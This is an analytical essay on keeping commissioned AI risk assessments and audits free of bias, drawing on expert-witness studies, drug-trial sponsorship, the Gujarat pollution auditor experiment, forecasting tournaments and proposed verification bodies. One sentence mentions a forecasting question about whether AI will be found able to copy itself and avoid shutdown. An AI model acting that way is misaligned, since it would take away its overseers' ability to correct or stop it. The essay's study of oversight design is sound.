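Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give offenders higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defence. The largest gap between the sides was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would then score an offender higher than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no gap. Not every expert was biased. Otzipka and Volbert (2026) point out in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* that the effect was clearer on a checklist of psychopathic traits than on a more standardised instrument.

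The researchers assigned each expert to a side, so the gap can't be due to lawyers hiring people who already agreed with them. In real cases lawyers do this, and experts also choose their clients. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose death penalty cases they would accept. Most would work for either side or the court, but 9 percent would accept the defence or the court and refuse the prosecution. This group opposed the death penalty more strongly than the rest. Nobody would work only for the prosecution. Team B's organisers picked people with a known view, so any effect of working for them added to the effect of that selection.

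Later experiments have had mixed results. Otzipka and Volbert asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to judge whether an alleged victim's account was credible. Letters told them that the defence, the alleged victim's lawyer or the court had hired them. Their ratings did not differ significantly by side, but those working for the defence put more weight on evidence against the account than those working for the alleged victim's lawyer did. Half the participants used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a method designed for intelligence analysts, which involves scoring each piece of evidence against several explanations. The method made no significant difference, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

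Like the psychologists, threat assessors judge ambiguous files for a client whose wishes they can often guess. Their instruments are less standardised, which probably leaves more room for bias. But a lawyer's preferred answer is obvious, while an official who commissions a study of AI may not have one. The court evidence therefore applies best to commissions like Team B's, where the client's preferred answer was plain, and less well to a team with varied members who can challenge one another's scores.

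### When a company pays for the test

Drug companies pay for many trials of their own products. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, found that company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report favourable results and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. The usual checks for flawed methods did not explain the difference. The sponsored studies' conclusions also matched their results less often than those of other studies did, which is a good reason to read the results as well as the summary.

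*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) compares trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors, to account for the possibility that companies simply sponsor trials of better drugs. For example, the manufacturer Wyeth paid for fourteen trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. It did better in only one of the three trials that others funded. Across all the drugs in the data, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

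The trials were double-blind, so neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which drug. Oostrom found little sign that sponsors had designed the trials to favour their products. Most of the gap arose because trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well. The gap shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other medical research practices were changing at the same time.

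The drug evidence applies most directly to audits that AI companies buy. A company that commissions five evaluations and publishes the most flattering one can mislead the public even if all five evaluators were honest. Requiring the company to register every audit before it starts would show which ones it didn't publish. Governments can also release assessments selectively, and a confidential register open to a legislative committee would help there. The drug evidence is less relevant to a single contractor's report that the government has promised to publish, since there are no other reports to hide.

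### How much should an official learn from a slanted report?

An official who knows that a team leans one way doesn't have to ignore it. Bayes' rule gives the right adjustment:

chance of serious risk after an alarm = (chance of serious risk × chance of an alarm if the risk is serious) ÷ overall chance of an alarm

Suppose the official starts with a 10 percent chance that a risk is serious. In 1,000 such cases, 100 would be serious and 900 would not. A neutral team that raises the alarm in 90 percent of the serious cases and 20 percent of the others would raise 90 correct alarms and 180 false ones, so its alarm should raise the official's estimate to 33 percent (90 / 270).

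A team that leans towards alarm might warn in 98 percent of serious cases and 80 percent of the others. In 1,000 cases, 100 of them serious, it would raise 818 alarms, and 98 would be right. An alarm from this team should therefore raise the estimated probability of serious danger only from 10 to 12 percent. The team misses fewer real dangers than the neutral team, but its warnings are much less informative because it would probably have issued them even if the case were not serious.

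| Team | Alarms in serious cases | Alarms in other cases | Estimate after an alarm | Estimate after reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 90% | 20% | 33% | 1.4% |
| Leans towards alarm | 98% | 80% | 12% | 1.1% |
| Leans towards reassurance | 20% | 2% | 53% | 8.3% |

The last row might describe an auditor who wants a company's repeat business. Reassurance from this auditor barely changes the official's estimate, but a warning raises it to 53 percent, because such an auditor would seldom warn without a strong reason. Similarly, reassurance from a team that usually warns is slightly more informative than reassurance from a neutral team, although the official would receive it in only 18 percent of cases. RAND's 2024 null result on biological attacks therefore deserves some extra weight, given its donors' worries about AI risk.

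A second alarming report from another team with the same lean would raise the estimate only from 12 to about 14 percent, even if the teams worked independently. Several worrying reports from like-minded authors therefore give an official less evidence than their number suggests.

These rates are invented, and no one has measured them for real AI assessors. Well-calibrated expert estimates for models of this kind are hard to get, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Misjudging a team's lean matters a good deal. An official who mistook the alarm-leaning team for a neutral one would arrive at 33 percent instead of 12, and one who wrongly dismissed a neutral team as alarmist would make the opposite mistake.

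The calculation also assumes that a report gives only a conclusion. But when a biased team presents a fact that others can check, the official can judge that fact directly. For example, Team B was right that the Backfire bombers carried refuelling probes, regardless of its members' views of the Soviet Union.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Discounting a slanted report is worse than getting an honest one. The best evidence that a change in the rules can produce honest reports comes from Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

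Under the old system's strict rules, auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and hardly anyone checked the work. Auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, usually less than the cost of a proper set of readings, so some auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

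Duflo and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 473 plants to a new arrangement with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, high enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Technical staff from an independent agency repeated a fifth of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
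- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat ones.

Under the old arrangement, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new one reduced false reports by 80 percent. Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from choosing more honest auditors.

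Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants cut their emissions most, probably because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. Honest reports changed the plants' behaviour because the regulator was ready to act on them. The White House accord has no comparable penalty.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so no one can tell which had the largest effect. Some non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy payments helped. Duflo and colleagues also warned that the results might not apply to other industries.

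### Which parts could work for AI?

Central payment is the easiest part to copy because it works even with only a few auditors. An AI company could pay into a fund at a fixed rate and have no say in who receives the money. A government could similarly let an office with no role in AI policy choose the contractors for its commissions and approve the payments.

Repeat checks would work for narrow technical claims. A second team could take the same saved version of a model and rerun a fifth of the tests, or compare a sample of the auditor's findings with the company's logs. The checkers would need the same access as the auditor, which some companies would resist. Most AI dangers also have no equivalent of a legal emission limit. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, so two honest teams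 might disagree because they used different methods. Paying for accuracy has the same problem, and it can't work at all for a forecast about the next thirty years.

Random assignment needs a larger pool of auditors. If only three teams can test whether a model can help someone make biological weapons, and two of them already work for its developer, only one independent team is left to choose. The pool would grow if a central fund promised steady work to newcomers, but that would take years.

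### Disclosure, recusal and later jobs

Most conflict-of-interest rules regulate the people involved rather than the payment. Disclosure is the easiest to adopt. Readers respond to it, and Oostrom cites some evidence that physicians discount trials funded by drug companies. But readers have to guess how large the discount should be. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was too high. When those advisers had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough to make up for it.

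Disclosure is more useful over the long run. Researchers could measure the effect of drug company money only because so many trials named their sponsors. If every AI assessment listed its funders and its authors' recent employers, researchers could eventually measure the effect of those ties too.

Recusal removes a person from decisions that affect their own interests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) endorses a rule that no one should evaluate a company in which they or their immediate family directly hold shares. The rule is easy to enforce and removes an obvious motive, but it would not remove the effect that Murrie and colleagues found. The experts in that study owned no part of either side and had only received a fee and met with a lawyer.

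Assessors may be eager to please an AI company that could later hire them, and a required wait before taking such a job would reduce that incentive. American law already has a similar rule for auditing, which bars an accounting firm from auditing a company for a year if one of the company's top executives recently worked on its audit at the firm. But AI companies pay far more than governments and non-profits do, so a long ban might deter good people from becoming assessors. A rule about company jobs would also not have applied to the Gladstone co-author who went into political fundraising.

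The case for these limits on shares and jobs rests mostly on common sense rather than experiments. Relying on such rules alone is risky, since auditors in Gujarat filed false reports even though they were already subject to rotation and could lose their certificates.

### Balance on National Academies panels

A 1997 law governs how the National Academies, private institutions that advise the US government on science, choose their panels. A panel member may not have a conflict of interest relevant to the work unless the Academies decide that it is unavoidable and disclose it promptly and publicly. The panel as a whole must be fairly balanced, and the public can comment on proposed members before the list is final.

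The Academies would usually keep someone with a financial interest, such as a shareholder, off a panel, but they can appoint someone with a strong opinion if others on the panel disagree. This approach suits AI risk well, because many of the people who have studied it longest have taken a public position. A panel like Team B's would have failed the balance requirement, while the Rumsfeld Commission came closer to meeting it.

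The rules are weakest where they let the Academies themselves decide which conflicts are unavoidable and what counts as balance. Federal agencies also pay for much of the Academies' work, so the Academies have some reason to keep them satisfied. It is hard to tell whether the rules make the Academies' reports more accurate, since few reports contain forecasts that anyone could score.

### The AI commission in court

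The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires many of the outside committees that advise the government to announce their meetings, admit the public and publish their records. It also calls for balanced membership, but the wording is too general for courts to apply easily.

A lawsuit over the records of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence tested the Act's reach. Congress created the commission in 2018 to recommend AI policy. Its fifteen members included executives from Google, Oracle and Amazon, which compete for defence contracts. Its chairman, Eric Schmidt, was a former chief executive of Google with large investments in AI. The commission met entirely in private for its first year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, began asking for records in February 2019 and sued that September, according to EPIC's *FOIA Cases*.

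The group won two rulings. In December 2019 Judge Trevor McFadden ruled that the commission was a government agency and had to release existing records on request under the Freedom of Information Act. That left open whether it also had to hold public meetings, because the government argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. In *EPIC v. AI Commission* (2020), the judge held that the commission was both, so it also had to hold public meetings. EPIC (2020) reported that the commission announced its first public plenary meeting for 20 July 2020. The parties settled in July 2021 (Bloomberg Law, *Artificial Intelligence Commission Records Dispute Resolved*, 2021), four months after the commission published its final report.

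Openness therefore came late, and it did not cover the most relevant document. In *Playing Both Sides*, Winters (2022) wrote that Schmidt had filed a 38-page disclosure of his financial interests and that the government withheld all of it. Winters was a lawyer at EPIC, so this is one side's account, but it matters because the public could attend meetings and still had no official list of what the chairman owned.

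The records revealed part of what the commissioners had heard, including an outside group's presentation that framed AI policy as direct competition with China. The commission's recommendations later focused on that competition. The presentation may not have caused this, because Schmidt had often said the same thing himself. Neither law changed who sat on the commission.

The Act also leaves large gaps. It generally doesn't cover contractors' reports or private drafts like those RAND sent to the White House, and it exempts committees that advise the CIA. It does cover the President's science council, so at least some of the work on the AI report that Clayton's task force commissioned should happen in public.

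### What if all the experts have ties?

Strict conflict-of-interest rules could exclude most of the people who understand the subject and leave a panel with little knowledge of it. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading companies and the evaluators those companies hire. Many of these people share friends, professional networks and ideas about which risks matter.

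That trade could be a bad one, because ignorance can make a report as uninformative as bias does. Suppose a perfectly neutral but inexpert team raises the alarm in 60 percent of serious cases and 50 percent of the others. By Bayes' rule, its alarm would raise a 10 percent estimate to just under 12 percent, about the same as an alarm from the biased team above. Expertise mattered in the dispute over Iraq's aluminium tubes, where the centrifuge specialists were the ones who got it right.

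The objection is a strong argument against a blanket ban but a much weaker one against limiting what people with ties may do. A company engineer can explain a test to a panel and answer its questions without writing the conclusions. Former employees can identify the records an auditor should request, and someone else can interpret them. A panel also needs skills that are common outside AI, such as statistics, computer security and accident investigation, and people from those fields are less likely to have worked for the companies. Where only one person has the necessary knowledge, the Academies' exception for unavoidable conflicts is a reasonable model, as long as the panel explains publicly why it could find no one else.

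Conflicts of interest that come from shared beliefs are harder to deal with than those that come from owning stock, because an expert can't sell off the conviction that AI will probably kill everyone, or that the whole idea is absurd. Kalkar and colleagues admit that they do not know how to measure or contain such conflicts and call for more research. Until someone finds a better method, appointing people who disagree is probably the most practical protection.

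### Proposals for verification bodies

Several American legislatures took up independent verification organisations in 2026. These would be expert bodies, usually with a state licence or designation, that check whether an AI system meets set requirements. The laws and bills that Kalkar and colleagues compare differ most in whether a company has to use such a body.

| Measure | Status | Duty on AI developers | Rule for verifiers |
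|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Enacted September 2026 | None | Must show expertise, independence and documented methods to win a state designation |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Enacted May 2026 | None; companies can volunteer | State selects up to five for a pilot |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted July 2026 | Yearly audit for large developers from 2028 | Must be competent and financially independent of developers |
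| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced December 2025 | None | Can lose a licence if no longer independent |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress July 2026 | Assessment every six months for the largest developers | Commerce Department licenses them |

Illinois has the strongest law in force because large developers cannot opt out. Its effect will depend largely on what "financially independent" means in practice. If a developer can hire its own auditor and replace it the following year, the auditor has the same reason to please its client as the auditors in Gujarat had, even if it owns no shares in the developer.

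Kalkar and colleagues propose to remove that reason. Companies would have to pay into a common fund, and a separate administrator would choose the verifier for each job. A company could object to the choice only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification. Verifiers would earn their fees by completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found, and could not sell advice to the companies they examined. An oversight body would review some evaluations at random and others after complaints, and could suspend verifiers for serious failures. If a company withheld evidence, the verifier could report that it had too little to reach a conclusion, rather than pass the company.

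This is close to the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. The main difference is that the administrator would pick verifiers by competitive bidding or rotation, not by lottery. Bidding makes it easier to match a team's skills to a difficult job, but it gives the administrator discretion that companies would have good reason to try to influence. If more than one bidder qualified, choosing among them at random would remove most of that discretion.

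The proposal also has some of the weaknesses it is meant to fix. The people who wrote it work for organisations concerned with AI evaluation, some of which could benefit from a large new market for it. It would have verifiers cover everyday uses such as school tutoring software as well as catastrophic risks, and it attributes the present focus on catastrophe to developers' priorities. Everyday harms need attention, but covering them would spread a small supply of evaluators more thinly. Most of the supporting bodies, including the fund administrator, do not exist yet.

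In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their offices with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators should see far more than an outsider with an ordinary account. But they will spend their days among the people whose work they judge, and the experts in Murrie's study shifted their scores after much less contact. Without waiting for a new law, the companies could reduce this risk of bias by paying the evaluators through a common fund and letting someone else choose them.

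## How can the question and the reasoning be protected from advocacy?

Even an assessor with no stake in the answer can mislead a government that asks a slanted question. If an official asks a contractor to show how AI could cause a catastrophe, an honest contractor will look for ways it could happen and probably find some. The report may be accurate and still contain no estimate of how likely any of them is. An official who prefers reassurance can similarly get it by asking an auditor to confirm that a company's safeguards are adequate.

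Better terms of reference would replace either request with four questions. The numbers and dates here are examples.

| Part | Instead of "Show how AI could cause a catastrophe" | Instead of "Confirm that the safeguards are adequate" |
|---|---|---|
| What could happen | By which routes could AI help to kill more than 10 million people, and what would each require? | Which of those routes do the safeguards cover, and which do they leave open? |
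| How likely | What is the chance of each by the end of 2035 if policy stays as it is? | How often will each safeguard fail in ordinary use before the end of 2027? |
| What would change the answer | Which findings in the next two years would raise the estimate, which would lower it, and by how much? | Which test result or incident would show that a safeguard is inadequate? |
| What warning would come first | What would people see before the harm, how long before, and who could see it? | What would the first sign of failure be, and who outside the company would learn of it? |

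The Rumsfeld Commission answered a question about what could happen, and such an answer is very hard to prove wrong. Adding a date and a probability lets someone check it later. Including the words "if policy stays as it is" prevents the authors from assuming a government response that their own report might prompt.

Assessors who can't defend a single figure can give a range. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) borrows methods from nuclear power and aerospace and proposes that assessors use broad bands of likelihood, such as powers of ten, and record the evidence and assumptions behind each. A band from 0.1 to 1 percent is wide, but it is much more informative to an official than the word "could". Assessors should also say whether their figure is a floor, a best estimate or a ceiling. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that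 covers only some of the routes to harm will tend to underestimate the total.

The third question is a good test of whether the authors are open to evidence, because the answers have to add up. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, gives an example in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 25 percent and names a finding that has a 20 percent chance of appearing. If it appears, the estimate will fall to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, the estimate will rise to 29.7 percent:

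current estimate = (20% × 6.2%) + (80% × 29.7%) = 25%

An author who says one result would raise the estimate must accept that the opposite result would lower it. Team B broke this rule when it treated the absence of a Soviet submarine-detection system as a sign that one might exist.

A commissioner can check draft terms by asking whether a contractor could answer "very unlikely" and still fulfil the contract. A contractor told to show how AI could cause a catastrophe could hardly do that. The commissioner could also easily have two specialists, one who fears the danger and one who doubts it, comment on the terms before anyone signs, much as intelligence agencies comment on the terms of a National Intelligence Estimate (NIE).

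### Does it help to appoint an opponent?

Good terms won't prevent a group from settling on an answer too early. One remedy is a devil's advocate, someone who argues against the favoured conclusion whatever they believe. *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk, 1995) reports an experiment in which groups given a devil's advocate's criticism considered more solutions to a case problem, and recommended a better one, than groups given only expert advice. They also did better than groups using dialectical inquiry, which sets a plan against a counter-plan built on opposite assumptions. A rival team is closer to dialectical inquiry than to devil's advocacy, so the experiment is a small piece of evidence for criticising the first team's draft rather than commissioning a second draft from a rival team.

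An assigned critic is a poor substitute for a sincere one, however. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared people facing a real minority view with people facing three versions of a devil's advocate, and those facing the real minority produced more and better solutions. In an earlier study, the devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more reasons for what they already believed. This is a danger for official assessments, because a team may come out of a staged critique more confident without having learned anything.

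*Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002) reports a similar result from a study of 201 employees and managers. The researchers asked people which option they favoured, then formed groups of three that either agreed or disagreed, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. Groups look for information that supports the option they favour, and real disagreement reduced this more than a devil's advocate did, partly because it made the groups less confident.

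Genuine disagreement and an assigned devil's advocate may work best together. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups divide money between two alternatives over several rounds to see whether they would persist with a losing choice. The groups persisted less when their members had started out disagreeing and one member also played devil's advocate.

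These were short tasks for small groups, so we can't tell from them how a panel would behave over a year. The researchers could find the real dissenters only because people had recorded their preferences before the discussion began. A panel on AI risk could easily take the same precaution by collecting each member's private estimate before the first meeting. If everyone's estimate is between 10 and 20 percent, the commissioner should look for more members before appointing a devil's advocate.

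Software can now do part of the critic's job. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem in which each member held some facts that the others lacked, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling them. In two-thirds of the groups, an AI system that did not know the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against an early consensus. Of the groups with the AI system, 56.5 percent unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 32.6 percent of those without it.

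That is a large improvement, but the test gave all three forms of help together, so the devil's advocate may have contributed little. The AI also made groups more likely to vote unanimously, which they had to do to succeed. Some of the gain may therefore have come from easier agreement, which would not help with a question where nobody knows the answer. A panel assessing the dangers of AI would also have to consider who built its AI facilitator.

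No experiment described here tested whether recording dissent in the final text makes a report more accurate. A recorded dissent can preserve a correct view, as it did when the Energy Department disputed the purpose of Iraq's aluminium tubes. But few members of Congress read far enough to see how serious that dispute was. A dissent should therefore appear next to the conclusion it disputes, on the first page if the conclusion is there.

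### Do structured techniques improve the reasoning?

Intelligence agencies also try to counter bias with set procedures called structured analytic techniques. The best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the evidence-scoring method that made no significant difference for the psychologists in Otzipka and Volbert's experiment.

The method did no better with real analysts. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (2019), Dhami, Belton and Mandel randomly assigned fifty analysts to use it or not on a problem with a calculable answer. Analysts trained in the method did not follow all its steps. The evidence that it reduced confirmation bias was mixed, and it may have made judgments less consistent and less accurate. Analysts using it were also less likely to consider how common each explanation was to begin with.

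The method's layout may be part of the problem because it gives each item of evidence its own row, which makes it easy to forget that several items come from one source. An analyst who entered each of Curveball's hundred or so reports on Iraqi biological weapons separately would have had about a hundred rows of support that all depended on one unreliable source.

RAND's *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2016) was more encouraging, though it measured something else. Its pilot review found that intelligence publications using these techniques generally covered a broader range of outcomes than others did, but in some cases readers could not see the main assumptions or the logic. It also found that the agencies did not systematically evaluate whether the techniques worked, and it suggested controlled experiments.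 For now, the techniques are a reasonable way to generate possibilities, but a commissioner should not accept their use as proof that a judgment is sound.

### An office that did not recommend

Someone who has to recommend a policy has a reason to make the findings support it. The US Congress spent more than twenty years trying to keep findings separate from recommendations through its Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which it created in 1972. A board of six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, approved the OTA's studies, and the chair alternated between the two houses.

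For each major study, the staff of the congressional Office of Technology Assessment recruited an advisory panel of specialists and interested parties and sent drafts to outside reviewers. Panel members did not have to endorse the result, so the staff could use their criticism without negotiating every sentence. The finished report set out several policy options and their likely effects, and left the choice to Congress. In *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996), the political scientist Bruce Bimber argued that the office stayed neutral because it served committees and members from both parties and needed the support of both.

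The office produced roughly 750 reports, some of them on catastrophic threats. Its *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) estimated that 100 kilograms of anthrax spores released over Washington could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people, depending largely on the weather. This gave legislators a range and the main reason it was so wide. But the estimate covered the damage from an attack, not its likelihood, and someone who quoted only the upper figure could use it to support almost any argument for more spending.

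Leaving out recommendations did not keep OTA out of political fights. In a 1984 paper for the office, the physicist Ashton Carter judged that a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. President Reagan had just made that defence a national goal, and defence officials attacked the paper. Carter had not recommended any program, but a finding that a policy can't work is hard to separate from advice to drop it.

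In 1995 a new Republican majority wanted to cut Congress's own spending, including the Office of Technology Assessment, which cost about $20 million a year. Critics called its studies slow, since a major one could take two years, and some Republicans thought it leaned towards the Democrats. The House voted to keep a smaller version, but the final budget paid only for closing the office, and it shut that September. The closure is poor evidence that the method failed, because few of the critics showed that the findings were wrong. It does suggest that a neutral adviser may have few people willing to fight for its budget, even if many readers are satisfied with its work.

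There is also no good measure of whether the office was more accurate than advisers who made recommendations, and authors can still slant a report by choosing which options to list. The case for separating findings from recommendations is that officials who reject a plan can keep the findings, and readers can distinguish evidence from preference. A government that wants both can commission the findings first, finalize their text, and hire someone else to propose policies. The State Department received Gladstone's technical survey before the company's action plan, but the same three people wrote both.

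### What forecasting tournaments can measure

Numerical forecasts make it harder to hide advocacy in vague language. The largest test of them on this subject was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The others were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease and related dangers. Participants made their own forecasts, then debated in teams, and could earn money for accuracy and for arguments that helped others.

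These were the median forecasts on AI, as Hadshar reported them with the institute:

| AI outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10 percent of humanity dies within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Fewer than 5,000 people survive | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did not materially move either side. They suggest that participants may have been looking for support for their own views, which is safer when nobody will soon prove them wrong. Participants who were most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

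The result has less flattering explanations. Participants commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* complained that comment threads were a bad place to resolve complicated disagreements and that replies could take a week. The experts were also unusual, since about 42 percent had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

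The institute tried again in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. Over eight weeks, the worried group's median estimate fell from 25 to 20 percent and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Many participants did not attribute their change to the arguments. Each side could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main cause of their disagreement. Open Philanthropy paid for the project and its staff helped to find the worried participants, which is a reason not to treat their 20 percent as the view of AI experts in general.

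The groups looked for questions whose answers would bring their views closer. One of the best was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer to close only about 5 percent of the gap, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Still, the sceptics cared much more about such demonstrations than about theory, so a commissioner trying to persuade sceptical officials would do better to pay for tests than for more argument.

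Thirty-eight of the 2022 tournament's 172 questions now have answers. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the institute reported that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. It did so in July 2025. But across all the answered questions, including those on climate and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individuals did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, and a panel can do that with little effort.

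The experts were less wrong than the superforecasters about AI progress, but this doesn't show that they were right about extinction, because short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with people's estimates of long-run risk. Faster progress should still raise the superforecasters' estimates, by their own reasoning. In a follow-up survey, their median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 percent if human-level AI arrived by 2070. The experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent on the same assumption, so much of the disagreement about the danger would remain even if the two groups agreed about the technology.

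Scoring can't settle that disagreement in time to be useful. If humanity survives to 2100, the squared-error rule used earlier for missile forecasts would give the superforecasters' 0.38 percent a penalty of about 0.00001 and the experts' 3 percent a penalty of 0.0009, so both would look almost perfect. If humanity goes extinct before then, nobody will be left to calculate the score. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary tournaments suit the subject badly, because feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for the outcome are hard to find.

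The tournament instead scored people on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of AI risk. That may mean they had better judgment, or only that superforecasters, who often know one another, are good at guessing what other superforecasters think.

### The 2026 forecasts and the effect of wording

The institute now surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. In May and June 2026 it asked them about a catastrophe caused by AI that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two speeds of progress up to 2030:

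| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Splitting the question this way lets an official see how much of the danger depends on the speed of progress. It doesn't show that slowing AI down would cut the risk fivefold, since a world with slow progress might differ in other ways too. The two groups don't differ simply in how readily they expect AI to do harm, because the superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts, 70 percent against 62, to a much smaller disaster that kills at least 50 people or costs $100 billion by 2050.

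The panel may still be too cautious in its forecasts of AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 percent success. Before the survey closed in May, METR reported a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. Officials can score such a forecast within a year and learn whether the panel keeps erring in the same direction.

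The wording of a question can matter more than the choice of panel. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) cites a survey in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how researchers asked. Estimates were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. The effect is probably smaller among people who already have a view, but the comparison should be easy to repeat with them. Until someone repeats it, assessors who rely on a survey should ask half the respondents for percentages and half for odds, and publish both results.

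### Rules for publication and later review

Outsiders can find that kind of problem only if they can see the exact questions. For example, readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, which announced the standing panel, noticed an error in how the institute had presented answers to a question about what other panelists would think. The institute corrected its report. Commissioned assessors should publish their terms of reference, their questions, how they combined the answers, and who paid for the work. Payment rules can reduce an assessor's motive to slant the result, but readers still need to see the method to find honest mistakes.

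A secret assessment should have an unclassified version, written by the same people and released on a date set in the contract. Critics could dispute the Rumsfeld Commission's reasoning because it published a summary, while people who heard of Team B through leaks had only its conclusions. Workshop participants whose views Jackson and colleagues collected favoured tiered disclosure for dangerous details. The public would get the higher-level findings, while only trusted technical bodies would see the detailed scenarios, the numbers or parts of the risk model's structure. The participants also suggested legal protection for people who report a danger before a remedy exists, since fear of a lawsuit is a strong reason to keep quiet.

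The contract should also give every author the right to publish a dissent, subject only to the same security review as the main text. A panel that must agree on every word can end up with only the claims its most reluctant member accepts. Some workshop participants had this worry about the UN climate panel, because they thought its consensus rules had left it open to pressure from governments that preferred lower estimates. However, a right to dissent means that an interested party needs only one friendly panel member to make a near-unanimous finding look disputed. Publishing how many members hold each view reduces that problem.

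Finally, the contract should set a date for someone other than the authors to compare the forecasts with events. Jackson and colleagues report broad agreement that a new model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption should trigger an update, and that a fixed schedule alone is not enough. That approach makes sense for revising an estimate, but a fixed date is better for judging the assessors, because officials who can choose when to look back may keep putting it off.

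Two years after a forecast about 2100 is made, reviewers can check the steps it relied on, even though they can't yet know whether it was right. If the forecast assumed that AI would help novices do laboratory work, a randomized trial can test that. If it assumed that companies would quickly detect the theft of a model, the record of thefts may show otherwise. Each failed step should change the estimate by roughly the amount the forecasters gave in advance.

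### The price in speed and secrecy

These safeguards take time, and AI changes quickly. A two-year OTA-style study would describe models that most people had stopped using by the time it was published. Governments can save some of that time by writing standard terms of reference, granting security clearances to a varied group of specialists in advance, and reusing the same forecasting questions each year. Even so, an assessment with real dissenters on the panel, outside reviewers and a public version will seldom be ready in a few weeks.

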